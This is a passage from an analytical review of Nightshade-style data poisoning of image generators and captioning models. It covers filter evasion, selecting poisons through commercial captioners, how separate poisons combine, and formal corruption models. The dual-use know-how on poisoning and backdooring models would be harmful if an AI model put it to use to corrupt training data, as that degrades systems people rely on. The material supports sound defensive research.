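Trainers then filter the pictures they have collected. A finished painting will usually pass the size and text-length rules that Schuhmann and colleagues used. Many trainers also score pictures for visual quality. Wu and colleagues tried a standard quality score on their own poisoned images. At a setting that discarded 5% of clean pictures, it removed 6% of the poisoned ones, hardly better than chance. Even images with twice the usual perturbation got through.

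Filters that compare a picture with its caption usually drop pairs with a CLIP score below 0.2. A Nightshade picture with an accurate caption should normally pass, because the perturbation targets the generator's encoder and not CLIP.

Developers also often remove near-identical pictures. If the artist posted a clean version of the dragon years ago, a developer may treat the poisoned version as a duplicate and keep the old one. For the same reason, posting one poisoned image on five sites may add only one training example.

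### When a machine writes the caption

Finally, the trainer may discard the artist's captions and have a model write new ones. Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade against this by replacing all the captions in the training data with ones generated by BLIP, an early captioning model. Nightshade's success rate fell by less than 6%. BLIP often named the target concept or something related to it, so the image generator trained on its captions still learned to associate the poisoned features with that concept.

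But BLIP's captions are short, so the test is weak evidence about the paragraph-long captions that many models now produce. A captioner may also use a different word from the artist's. If it describes an artist's "wyvern" as a dragon, training on the picture pushes "dragon" towards the app's target concept for "wyvern". Rare concepts are the ones that a small number of poisoned images can damage, and a captioner is probably also most likely to replace their names with more general words.

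### Poisoning the captioner instead

Wu and colleagues make a captioning model describe a picture of a statue as a cat. They alter the picture so that its features in the captioner's encoder move closer to those of a real cat photograph, and they change no colour value by more than 16 out of 255. A Nightshade user can attack "dog" only with pictures of dogs, but this method could in principle use any picture to attack any concept.

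The three open captioning models the team tested mislabelled an average of 91% of the perturbed pictures from a collection made up largely of detailed photographs, and 72% of those from LAION-Aesthetic. The team suspects that the plainer backgrounds in LAION-Aesthetic leave less room to hide a perturbation, as flat colours do with Nightshade. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) describes small image changes that still mislead several open captioning models.

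A small number of such pictures was enough to affect a generator. With 25 per concept in the fine-tuning data, Stable Diffusion 2.1 failed on the poisoned concepts 58% of the time, and with 50 it failed 82% of the time, compared with 9% for the unpoisoned model. The counts of 25 and 50 include only pictures that had already fooled the captioner, so a real attacker would have to post more.

Wu and colleagues also tried commercial captioning services whose models they could not inspect. Microsoft's service mislabelled 42% of the pictures and Google's 45%. An attacker can run each picture through such a service for a fraction of a cent and post only the ones it mislabels. Generators trained on pictures selected this way failed 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% with Google's. The group reported the weakness to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it had no security impact.

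Trainers can defend against poisoned images, but each defence has drawbacks. Checking how well each picture matched its new caption caught all of the basic poison while discarding 5% of clean pictures. When the researchers redesigned the perturbation to raise the match score, the same check caught only 6%. Choosing at random among captions from three models reduced mislabelling to 38%, but the generator still failed 60% of the time. DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, cut mislabelling to 1.7%. However, it damaged the pictures so much that over a quarter of the training set fell below the usual cut-off for caption match, and treating 50,000 images took more than 26 days on one graphics card.

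Researchers did all of this work in the laboratory, choosing the concepts and preparing the pictures themselves. The Nightshade guide describes no option for attacking a captioner, so these success rates should not count as evidence of what artists are doing now.

### Effects outside the laboratory

No one appears to have published a count of Nightshade images in any real training set, or documented a case of the tool damaging a model that a company had released.

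Such evidence would be hard to get, and for now any figure for the contamination rate ε in a real dataset is a guess. The University of Chicago team advises artists not to label treated pictures as poisoned, because trainers could then filter them out easily, but without labels the pictures are also harder to count. Many companies don't publish their training data, and one that found poison in it would have little reason to say so. Researchers could estimate the share of treated pictures in a recent public dataset by running a detector such as LightShed over it, which would be the most useful missing measurement.

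Nearly three years after Nightshade's release, popular generators still produce good images of dogs and castles. This is reasonable evidence against broad damage to common concepts. The evidence is much weaker for rare concepts, because a few hundred poisoned images might be enough to corrupt one and few users would notice a bad result.

The closest thing to a field test was a trial of Glaze by its developers on scenario.gg, a commercial service that fine-tunes models on pictures its customers upload. Shan reports that the service imitated artists successfully from untreated work but poorly from Glazed work. The researchers did not control how the company trained its models, which makes this a harder test than most. But the pictures went straight to the service without passing through a gallery site, crawler or filter, and the result concerns imitation of individual artists rather than damage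 to a base model.

Nightshade might also achieve its purpose without damaging any model. If it leads companies to spend money screening scraped pictures or to buy licensed ones, it has made scraping more expensive even if no poisoned image gets through. No company appears to have published what Nightshade has cost it, so this effect is as unmeasured as the damage to models.

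## What happens when many people poison separately

Any Nightshade images in a training set probably come from many artists who chose their pictures and tags independently. The combined effect depends on what those artists attacked. Two artists may both push "dog" towards "cat", they may push "dog" towards different concepts, such as "cat" and "cow", or they may attack different concepts, such as "dog" and "castle". Experiments cover the first and third cases reasonably well, but the second hardly at all.

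### Same target, same destination

A training program has no record of who made a picture. A hundred images that give dogs the features of cats do the same damage whether they come from one person or a hundred, as long as the images and captions are equally good. The single-concept experiments by Shan and colleagues therefore also test what happens when many people poison the same concept separately.

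People's separate contributions add up, but with quickly diminishing returns. In one set of tests on Stable Diffusion XL, going from 200 to 300 poisoned images raised the success rate only from 96% to 97%.

A hundred artists who each poison one image will probably do less damage to a model than one attacker who poisons a hundred. Much of Nightshade's strength seems to come from how uniform its poisoned image-text pairs are, and pairs made by separate artists would vary more. The artists' images may therefore partly work against one another, even when they all steer the model toward the same concept. Nobody has measured how much this weakens the attack.

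### Spread to related concepts

Poison aimed at "dog" also damages "puppy" and "husky". Shan and colleagues measured this spread in Stable Diffusion XL by grouping about 2,000 concepts according to their distance from the target. They calculated the distance between CLIP text encodings, as they did when counting related pictures.

| Distance from the target | Concepts in the group (average) | Failure with 100 poisoned images | With 200 | With 300 |
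|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the target) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models fail this test up to 8% of the time, so the figures in the last row don't indicate damage. At shorter distances, the poison spreads strongly enough that a trainer can't avoid it by changing "dog" in a user's prompt to "big puppy". Going from 200 to 300 poison images hardly affects the target concept, but it raises the failure rate from 36% to 55% for concepts at a distance of 6 to 9.

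Text distance does not capture some of the links that a model learns. "Dragon" and "fantasy art" are far apart in text distance, yet poison aimed at "fantasy art" damaged pictures of dragons. It also damaged images generated from the prompt "a painting by Michael Whelan", a well-known fantasy artist, but did not damage Van Gogh's style. The group tested 195 artists associated with 28 styles. After 200 poisoned images aimed at a style, prompts that gave only an artist's name failed between 91% and 96% of the time, depending on the model.

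In another experiment, the group chose captions close in meaning to the target concept, whether or not they contained the word. With 100 images, failures at a distance of 3 to 6 rose from 69% to 78%, while the success rate on the target fell only from 85% to 84%. Artists who each write "dog", "puppy" or "hound" would produce a similar mixture of captions. Some variety in wording therefore seems to weaken the attack on the target very little, provided that all the images push the model towards the same destination.

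### Same target, different destinations

Artists' poisons can still conflict in this way even if the app gives all users the same destination for a given tag, as the developers' description suggests, because poison spreads to related concepts. Suppose that one artist tags a picture "dog", another "husky" and a third "wolf", and that the app has a different destination for each tag. Each artist's poison then also affects the others' concepts and pulls them toward a different destination. A captioning model can create the same conflict by renaming the subject of a picture. This may well be the most common of the three cases in a real dataset.

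Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, study generators that several people alter in turn without coordinating. They argue in general terms that if one concept acquires several incompatible visual targets, the training signals compete and the link between word and picture becomes unstable. They did not measure this for Nightshade, because their experiments gave each attacker a separate set of concept pairs. They showed that a single model can hold several targets for one concept, but a different hidden trigger word activated each target, and artists' poisons have no trigger words.

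Conflicting poisons need not cancel out, as a simplified calculation shows. Let c be the encoding of a typical dog and a₁, a₂, … a_K the encodings of K destinations. Assume that each has length 1 and that all are at right angles to one another. A poisoned image with destination a_k shifts what the model should associate with "dog" by a_k − c. If the destinations are equally common, the average shift has length

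√(1 + 1/K)

This is about 1.41 for one destination and 1.12 for four, and it never falls below 1. The pulls towards the cat and the cow partly cancel, but the push away from the dog stays at full strength. The exact numbers mean little, because real encodings are not so neatly arranged and training does more than average its examples. But the calculation does show why the poison should be weaker, though still harmful, when people choose different destinations.

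The user may not notice the difference either. To someone who wanted a picture of a dog, a blurred mix of cat and cow is as useless as a clear picture of a cat.

Timing may also matter. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes two attackers who poison successive stages of a language model's training, each with a separate trigger. With one training method, each trigger had its own effect, and when a prompt contained both, the later poison dominated. With the other method, the earlier poison had no measurable effect. If image generators behave similarly, the destination in the most recent batch of pictures would dominate. This is a guess, because the result comes from a different kind of model and the two attackers used different triggers.

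The missing experiment is a simple comparison between a model trained on 200 images that push "dog" towards "cat" and a model trained on 200 images that push "dog" towards four different concepts, with 50 images for each.

### Different targets

Attacks on a few unrelated concepts appear to coexist. Shan and colleagues poisoned one model with 100 images that pushed "dog" towards "cat" and another 100 that pushed "fantasy art" towards "impressionism". A prompt with both produced a cat in something like an impressionist style. The evidence is a handful of sample pictures, with no success rates, but it is consistent with the two poisons changing mostly separate associations.

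*Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the laboratory that made Nightshade, gives firmer figures on how well the damage stays contained. The researchers trained five versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, each with a different poisoned concept that made up 1% of the training data. The models drew the poisoned concept correctly 12% of the time and 500 other concepts 83% of the time, compared with about 90% for a clean model.

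Research on image classifiers suggests that separate attackers can accidentally help each other. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) describes planting several hidden triggers in one classifier, which learned all of them fairly well and lost little accuracy on ordinary pictures. Combining the attacks weakened some and strengthened others. One attack used a single changed pixel as its trigger in a traffic-sign classifier. It failed completely on its own but worked more than 90% of the time alongside the others.

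### Hundreds of targets at once

The effect of poisoning changes when there are hundreds of targets. Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random from the training data and added 100 poisoned images for each. They then generated 20,000 images from ordinary captions and scored them in two ways.

The first score, alignment, is CLIP's rating of how well a picture fits its prompt. It is higher the more closely CLIP's encodings of the two point in the same direction. The second is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares generated pictures as a group with real photographs. An image-recognition network turns every picture into features, and then

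FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where μ_r and μ_g are the average features of the real and generated pictures, Σ_r and Σ_g describe how those features vary together, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Lower is better. The prompt plays no part in the formula, so a model could score well on FID while ignoring what users ask for.

The shares in the table below are calculated from the number of poisoned images and the number of clean ones, which was 100,000 for Stable Diffusion XL and 1 million for the model trained from scratch.

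| Model | Poisoned concepts | Poisoned images | Share of training data | Alignment | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| | 100 | 10,000 | 9% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| | 250 | 25,000 | 20% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| | 500 | 50,000 | 33% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| | 100 | 10,000 | 1% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| | 250 | 25,000 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
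| | 500 | 50,000 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| | 1,000 | 100,000 | 9% | 0.22 | 44.2 |

A model that produces pure noise scores 0.20 on alignment and 49.4 on FID, so a fall in alignment from 0.33 to 0.24 is about 70% of the way from a working model to noise. With 250 concepts poisoned, Stable Diffusion XL did worse on both measures than a generator from 2017. With 500 or more, even the prompts "a person" and "a painting" produced images close to random noise.

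The paper describes this as the work of "a moderate number of Nightshade attacks", which may be fair for the number of concepts but not for the amount of poison. At 250 concepts, a fifth of the training data was poisoned, or a third if the update contained only 50,000 clean pictures, as the paper's appendix says. Older poisoning attacks also needed roughly 20 percent. The experiment on Stable Diffusion XL is therefore poor evidence that scattered artists could wreck a whole model.

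The model trained from scratch is more worrying for trainers, because poisoning about 5% of its training data did comparable damage. In a dataset of 600 million pictures, 5% would still be 30 million poisoned images. If Nightshade has been downloaded about two million times, each download would have to lead to 15 images, on average, that get through every filter. Nobody has tested whether the required share stays the same for a dataset that large.

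Some of this damage may be ordinary spread from many poisoned concepts, added together. In the distance table, an average of 18 concepts lie within a distance of 6 from the target. If attackers chose 250 targets at random from the same 2,000 concepts, a typical concept would have about two targets within that distance. Ding and colleagues tried to rule out spread by looking at "seashell" and "balloon", which deteriorated even though they were more than 4.8 away from every poisoned concept. But that distance is too short to exclude spread, since concepts between 3 and 6 away failed 69% of the time in the earlier test.

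If whole-model damage comes largely from poisons whose effects spread and overlap, it is also the best available evidence of what happens when poisons push a concept toward different targets. Most concepts in such a model are close to several poisoned ones, each pushed toward its own target. The model produces incoherent pictures, with no sign that the poisons cancel out and leave the original concept intact.

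### A theory of collapse

Ding and colleagues call the general breakdown "implosion" and offer a theory of it. In this theory, the possible text encodings form a network, and the link between two encodings shows how similar their meanings are. The possible picture encodings form a second network of the same kind. Training a generator then amounts to learning from captioned pictures which text encoding belongs with which picture encoding.

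Their measure of alignment difficulty, AD, estimates how much a set of N examples forces the model to learn beyond what one would expect from general similarity:

AD = (α/N) · Σ d(x_i, y_i) + ((1 − α)/N²) · Σ |d_img(x_i, x_k) − d_txt(y_i, y_k)|

Here x_i is a picture, y_i is its caption, and every distance d lies between 0 and 1. The first sum covers all examples and measures how badly each picture fits its own caption. The second covers all pairs of examples and measures whether similar captions have similar pictures. If "dog" is paired with cats and "wolf" with trains, two similar captions have dissimilar pictures, and the second sum rises. The weight α is 0.8 in the main tests, so the first sum counts for more.

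According to the theory, poisoning a single concept barely makes the training data harder to learn, because the poisoned examples are a tiny share of it. The model can learn the false association about as easily as a true one, so it draws cats when asked for a dog. Poisoning many concepts makes the data harder to learn. The group conjectures that beyond some point the model can no longer learn all the associations and instead produces weighted averages of them, such as a mix of a cat, a train and a chandelier that doesn't depict anything recognizable.

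The theorem shows only that, for some arrangement of the poisoned data, difficulty increases with the number of poisoned concepts. The proof assumes that different concepts are completely distinct and that every poisoned concept has a different destination. It also fixes the number of poisoned images per concept, so more concepts always means more poison in total. The collapse remains a conjecture, and the group can't say at what level of difficulty it should happen, since that depends on the model.

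### What the tests support

To test the theory, Ding and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 further on 50,000 pictures, with 40 poisoned images and a randomly chosen destination for each attacked concept. They then prompted the model for "a photo of" each of 1,000 common concepts. They counted a picture as usable if it passed thresholds for both CLIP alignment and visual appeal. They avoided FID because earlier research had found it a poor guide to visual quality.

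| Poisoned concepts | Share of training data | Difficulty, false captions | Usable pictures, false captions | Difficulty, Nightshade images | Usable pictures, Nightshade images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88% | 0.441 | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 58% | 0.446 | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 42% | 0.453 | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 36% | 0.465 | 47% |

Within each kind of poison, usable pictures become rarer as difficulty rises, as the theory predicts. The poison damaged unpoisoned concepts about as much as poisoned ones. When Nightshade images targeted 500 concepts, the model drew 55% of the unpoisoned concepts correctly and 58% of the poisoned ones. Further training on 30,000 clean pictures only partly undid the damage, raising overall accuracy from 57% to 73%, compared with 90% for a clean model.

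The comparison between the two kinds of poison fits the theory less well. Nightshade images for 500 concepts have a slightly lower difficulty (0.465) than false captions for 100 concepts (0.470), yet they left fewer usable pictures. The likely reason is that the group computed difficulty with CLIP, which Nightshade's perturbations barely affect. The measure therefore understates how poorly the generator's internal features match their captions.

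More seriously, the measure may reflect little more than the amount of poison. For false captions, the first sum rises almost exactly in proportion to the poisoned share, while the second sum, which should reflect tangled relations between concepts, falls slightly. The group suggests that random destinations pull in uncoordinated directions, which "can either amplify or cancel each other's effects". That may be right, but the measurements then give little direct support to entanglement, the theory's central idea.

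A test with only ten categories of small pictures gives better support. With eight of the ten poisoned, almost a third of the training data was false, but the model still drew the two clean categories correctly 87% of the time. The group concludes that the associations were simple enough to learn even when they were wrong. This suggests that variety matters as well as quantity, though the results for clean categories were erratic and were worse (62%) with only two categories poisoned. In a second test, with 100 categories of photographs, the model collapsed, but by then every picture in the fine-tuning set was mislabelled.

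Wang and colleagues, working outside the Chicago laboratory, compared a version of Nightshade with their own method, with eight attackers altering one model in turn. Under Nightshade, the model's accuracy on ordinary prompts fell from 81% to 57% as the total number of poisoned concepts rose from 50 to 500, against 96% for a clean model. FID stayed between 20 and 22. Their own method, which is designed to keep the attackers' changes from interfering with each other, held accuracy at about 93% even with 500 concepts. A large number of false associations is therefore not enough by itself to ruin a model, and conflict between them probably causes much of the harm. These attackers altered the model directly and used trigger words, so the result doesn't show how many scraped pictures would have the same effect.

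None of these experiments keeps the total amount of poison fixed while changing how many concepts it covers. A fair test would spread the same 20,000 images over 5, 50 and then 500 concepts. Until someone runs it, we won't know whether artists harm a model more overall by concentrating on a few popular tags or by scattering their images over hundreds.

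## Which formal model of corruption fits

Statisticians have studied formal models of corrupted data, or corruption models, since the 1960s, and computer scientists since the 1980s. None of the standard models exactly describes what artists do, but each comes with theorems, and a trainer who wants a guarantee has to start from one.

### The pictures a trainer collects

Take one concept c, such as "dragon", and suppose that some of the artists who paint dragons use Nightshade. The image-caption pairs for c in the training set then follow

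P′_c = (1 − ε_c)·R_c + ε_c·T#S_c

P′_c is the probability distribution that gives the chance of getting each possible pair when one of the dragon pairs is picked at random. ε_c is the contamination rate for the concept, the share of its pairs in which the picture carries a perturbation. R_c is the distribution of all the other dragon pairs, including any pictures that tool users left untreated. S_c is the distribution of the treated pairs as they were before treatment. T is the tool, represented as a rule that turns a pair (x, y) into (x + δ, y) and leaves the caption y unchanged. The sign # marks a "push-forward", so sampling from T#S_c means drawing a pair from S_c and running the tool on it. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same notation for groups of people who edit their own data.

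T has to include whatever happens to a picture between the artist's computer and the training run. If a gallery site compresses every upload, T is Nightshade followed by compression, and the combination may move the features less than Nightshade alone.

If nobody had used the tool, the trainer would have collected

P_c = (1 − ε_c)·R_c + ε_c·S_c

so the tool's whole effect on the data is

P′_c − P_c = ε_c·(T#S_c − S_c)

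When artists poison their pictures, the poisoned versions replace the clean originals in the training data. The laboratory experiments tested only the effect of adding poisoned pictures. Shan and colleagues perturbed pictures from a part of LAION-5B that they had kept separate from the training data, then added them to the training set without removing any clean pictures.

Losing the originals matters when tool users make pictures that few other people make. Suppose that 2% of dragon pictures carry a perturbation, but that these include nearly all the ink-wash dragons. Then the generator has almost no clean examples of ink-wash dragons, even though 98% of dragon pictures are clean. Because Nightshade's users are unlikely to be a random sample of artists, S_c and R_c will usually differ, and ε_c will vary from concept to concept.

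### Huber contamination

The oldest candidate is the model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. The data follow (1 − ε)X + εN, where X is the distribution the trainer wants to learn and N is any noise distribution the adversary chooses. In *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) describe this adversary as able only to add outliers, and as oblivious, meaning that it chooses N without seeing the clean examples.

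With X = R_c and N = T#S_c, the formula for artists is identical to Huber's. But the trainer wants to recover P_c, the pictures that would have existed without the tool, rather than R_c. A method that recovered R_c perfectly would return dragon pictures with hardly any ink-wash among them. If the tool users were a random sample of contributors, S_c, R_c and P_c would be the same, and whether artists added pictures or replaced them would not affect the distribution.

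Most of the theory concerns the simple task of estimating an average. When the clean data follow a bell curve, every method has an error of at least order ε, however much data it gets. The proof takes two bell curves whose centres are about ε apart. They overlap so much that an adversary can make them identical by mixing a little noise into each, so nobody who sees the result can tell which curve the clean data came from.

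In one dimension, the median reaches this limit. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, gives the median's error as on the order of 1/√n + ε for n examples, even against an adversary who inspects the sample and chooses which points to replace. By contrast, a single extreme value can shift the ordinary average by any amount.

If a trainer takes the median of each image coordinate separately, the error can grow to the order of ε√d, where d is the number of coordinates. A latent in Stable Diffusion 2 has 16,384 numbers, so √d is 128, and at ε = 2% the possible error rises from about 0.02 to about 2.6 standard deviations, ignoring constant factors. Methods published since 2016 run in reasonable time and keep the error to the order of ε√log(1/ε), or about 0.04 standard deviations at the same ε.

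These figures assume that the clean data follow a bell curve with a known spread, and the latents of dragon pictures surely do not. If the trainer knows only that the spread is limited, the floor rises from ε to √ε, which is about 0.14 when ε is 2%.

Huber's adversary can also do far more than Nightshade, which only moves a picture's features to those of an ordinary cat. If 2% of dog pictures get a cat's features, the average features of "dog" move 2% of the way to "cat". By the theory of averages this is a weak attack, but about that much poison ruined a concept in the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch. Robust statistics describes what a well-designed estimator can achieve, and the usual way of training a generator wasn't designed to resist corruption.

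The gap probably doesn't come from using short, plain test prompts. The group found that in a version of Stable Diffusion XL trained with 200 poisoned images per concept, prompts such as "a dog in Amazon rainforest" failed 90% of the time, compared with 91% for "a photo of a dog".

A close relative of Huber's model suits artists better. It lets the adversary add and remove examples, as long as the total variation distance between the clean and corrupted distributions stays below ε. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event (it also limits how well anyone can detect the change). For artists,

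TV(P_c, P′_c) = ε_c·TV(S_c, T#S_c) ≤ ε_c

because total variation never exceeds 1. The artists' data therefore fall within this model at rate ε_c whoever the tool users are, and however unusual their work is.

### Malicious and nasty noise

Computer scientists developed their own models of corruption for classifiers. Their setting is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, in which a learner gets labelled examples and must find a rule that, with high probability, makes few mistakes on new ones. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) define the two main kinds of adversary precisely in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*

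Leslie Valiant proposed the malicious noise model in 1985. Each time an example is drawn, there is an independent probability ε that an adversary may replace the example with any other, under any label. The adversary knows the earlier examples but not the later ones, and it can't choose which examples it gets to replace.

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, gave the adversary that choice. A nasty adversary sees the whole clean sample and then picks which examples to corrupt. The only limit is that the number of corrupted examples must follow the same distribution as the number of heads in n tosses of the coin.

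Michael Kearns and Ming Li showed that, under malicious noise at rate ε, the best error a fixed rule can guarantee is ε/(1 − ε). Under nasty noise, it is 2ε. When ε is 2%, these limits are 2.04% and 4%. Rules that make some choices at random can do somewhat better. *Sample efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* points out that a larger sample does not remove the limit for malicious noise.

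Blanc and colleagues' proofs show how an adversary can need fewer changes when replacing examples than when adding them. Suppose one clean example settles a question, and the learner lets contradictory examples cancel out. An adversary who can only add examples needs two false ones, one to cancel the clean example and another to determine the answer. An adversary who can replace examples needs only to change the clean example's label. Artists can replace their own pictures, but they can neither add nor replace anyone else's.

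Malicious noise is a poor fit because under that model every picture has the same chance of being corrupted, no matter who made it. At a rate of 2%, about 98% of the examples of every kind of dragon, including ink-wash dragons, would stay clean.

Nasty noise covers artists if the training pairs are independent draws. A nasty adversary could look through the clean sample, find every picture that a tool user would have treated, and run Nightshade on it. With independent draws, the number of such pictures follows the distribution that the definition requires, so any guarantee against nasty noise at rate ε also holds against artists. The independence is doubtful, though, since a crawler that finds an artist's portfolio may take all of it at once. In some other models, whole sources are either good or bad. Those models would suit artists who treat everything they post, if the trainer knew which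 pictures came from the same person.

The drawback of the nasty-noise model is that it is too pessimistic. Its adversary can pick the pictures whose removal does the most harm and write any caption, and artists can do neither. How much this stronger adversary raises the trainer's error depends on the setting. The increase is small when the learner must handle every possible distribution of clean examples. Blanc and colleagues show how to turn an efficient method with error e under malicious noise into one with error only slightly above e(1 − ε) + ε under nasty noise. If e is the best possible value, ε/(1 − ε), this expression equals 2ε.

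When the distribution of clean examples is fixed and known, nasty noise can be far harder to tolerate than malicious noise. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, there are learning problems in which an efficient method tolerates malicious noise at some rate, but no efficient method tolerates nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. The same holds for any smaller fraction, with a suitable choice of problem. In these problems, a small share of the examples contains an encoded key, and no efficient method can learn the rest without it. A nasty adversary can erase the whole key, while a malicious one can spoil only part of it.

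The ink-wash dragons are a mild version of this, since they are a small group of pictures with information that the rest of the dataset lacks. Nobody appears to have measured how many concepts depend on such groups, or how often artists apply Nightshade to the pictures in them. The theorems also concern classifiers that choose between two labels, so the percentages don't apply directly to generated pictures.

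### Small changes in pixels, large ones in features

The models so far do not account for how small the tools' perturbations are. Total variation treats a picture with one altered pixel as a completely different picture.

Wasserstein distance takes the size of changes into account. It is the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2024), in *Robust Distribution Learning with Local and Global Adversarial Corruptions*, use it to study data in which an adversary changes a share ε of the examples arbitrarily and shifts the rest by an average of at most ρ. They give an efficient method for estimating the clean distribution, with error measured in Wasserstein distance. *Optimal Robust Estimation under Local and Global Corruptions* (2024) studies the same mixture of large and small changes with a stronger adversary.

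Artists, by contrast, leave most of the data unchanged and make small changes to the rest. If m is the average distance the tool moves a picture, the Wasserstein distance between P_c and P′_c is at most ε_c·m. At ε_c = 2% and Nightshade's visibility limit of 0.07, this bound is 0.0014. This figure only indicates the scale, because LPIPS, the measure behind that limit, is not strictly a distance. A person comparing the two datasets would see almost no difference.

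The same formula applies to features, but in that case m is roughly the distance between a dog image's features and a cat image's. Nightshade's corruptions are therefore small when measured in pixels but gross when measured in the encoder's output, which the denoiser trains on.

The encoder's sensitivity limits how far a small change in pixels can move a picture's features. If that sensitivity is at most L, the features shift by no more than L times the change in the pixels. Nightshade works because the encoders it was built for have a large L, at least in the directions that its search finds. A guarantee stated in pixels would be useful to a trainer whose encoder had a small L. For other trainers, the limit on pixel changes mainly explains why nobody notices the poison.

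### Label noise that people cannot see

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) studies a milder kind of corruption, in which each label flips with the same probability, below one half, regardless of the example. Blanc and colleagues note that many efficient methods can, with some modification, reach any desired accuracy as long as this probability is not too close to one half. In the class-conditional version, the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class. For example, 3% of cats might be labeled "dog" while every dog is labeled correctly.

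To a human viewer, a Nightshade picture matches its caption, but the denoiser receives nearly the same input as it would from a cat photograph falsely captioned "dog". In the generator's feature space, the data therefore resemble class-conditional label noise between the target concept C (here, dog) and the destination concept A (cat).

At the 2% poisoning level, clean pictures of the target concept outnumber the poisoned ones by fifty to one, so the correct association is still in the data. A learning method designed for label noise could in principle recover it, but no one seems to have trained a generator on Nightshade images with such a method.

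Nightshade's poisoned images are more uniform than ordinary label noise, which would attach the caption "dog" to all sorts of cat pictures, including blurred ones and cats half hidden under sofas. That uniformity seems to give Nightshade much of its strength, so a random-noise model would underestimate the damage from each poisoned image.

The other problem is that label noise is normally a property of the dataset, but here it also depends on the trainer. Two companies may download the same file. One uses an encoder like the one Nightshade targets, so it effectively gets a cat captioned "dog". The other uses a different kind of encoder and may get a slightly odd dog with a correct caption. The effective rate of label noise could be 2% for the first company and close to zero for the second. Neither Angluin and Laird's model nor the class-conditional one allows for this difference.

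### Algorithmic collective action

Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, start from the people who supply the data. They had in mind workers on online platforms, such as freelancers whose CVs a company sorts by algorithm. A share α of the users agree on a strategy h, and each applies it to their own data. The company then trains on

P = α·P* + (1 − α)·P_0

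where P_0 is the distribution of unaltered data and P* is what h makes of it. This is the formula for artists with h in place of T and α in place of ε_c, except that the members' original data have the same distribution as everyone else's. The members replace their own data, as artists do.

In the simplest strategy, members add a signal to their data, such as a hidden watermark, and change the label to one they want, y*. They succeed if the trained classifier also gives y* to new examples that carry the signal. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of related work, states the guarantee for a company whose classifier is the best possible one for the data it collected:

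S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α)·ξ

Here S(α) is the success rate and ξ is the share of ordinary data that happens to carry the signal already.

The classifier must answer y* wherever the members' examples outnumber all the others, so it can fail on a version of the signal only if α times that version's share of the members' data is no more than (1 − α) times its share of ordinary data. Summing over every version where it fails gives α·(1 − S) ≤ (1 − α)·ξ, and dividing by α gives the bound. If one ordinary example in a thousand carries the signal, a collective that supplies 1% of the data succeeds at least 90.1% of the time.

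Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 CVs, using a language model that tags each one with skills. Members needed to alter fewer than a hundred CVs for near-perfect success when they could change both the text and the label, and a few hundred when they could change only the text, which is closer to what an artist does.

Real classifiers are not perfect, and the general bound has an extra factor for this. Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of the analysis in a 2024 revision. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, write the bound as

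S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α)·ξ·((1 − e)Δ + e)/(1 − 2e)

where e measures how far the classifier is from optimal and Δ measures how strongly ordinary data favour some other label for the signal. With e = 0 and Δ = 1, it is the simpler bound again.

The simple bound gives no useful guarantee for Nightshade. It is strong when the signal is rare, but artists want to spoil the ordinary word "dog". In a generator, the caption acts as the input and the picture as the label, so the signal is the caption "dog". Every clean dog pair already has that caption, so ξ is 1 within the concept. The guaranteed success is then 1 − (1 − ε_c)/ε_c, which is positive only if more than half of the dog pictures are poisoned. At ε_c = 2% it is −48. A guarantee of 90% would take ten poisoned pictures for every clean one, whereas about one for every fifty was enough for the model that Shan and colleagues trained from scratch.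 This result doesn't contradict the bound, which is only a minimum, but the bound leaves most of Nightshade's success unexplained.

The factor Δ may partly explain this. In the CV experiments, the collective had to outweigh the strongest competing signal in the data, and a smaller collective was enough when Hardt and colleagues weakened the competing signals by scrambling some of the labels. Clean pictures of a concept may provide only weak competition because they are so varied. Suppose the clean dog pictures divide evenly into 50 kinds, and the poisoned ones are all of one further kind. The poisoned pictures become the most common kind once their number exceeds a fiftieth, or 2%, of the number of clean pictures.

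This example only illustrates how variety among clean pictures could help the poison. It uses the number 50 just to match the experiment, and it assumes that a generator always draws the most common kind of picture, whereas a real generator samples from what it has learned.

Artists also organise differently from the collectives in Hardt and colleagues' theory. Members of those collectives agree on a strategy, while Nightshade's users download one that the Chicago group designed. This difference matters little mathematically, because the theory requires only that everyone applies the same map. But each artist chooses a tag alone, so they may not all apply the same map.

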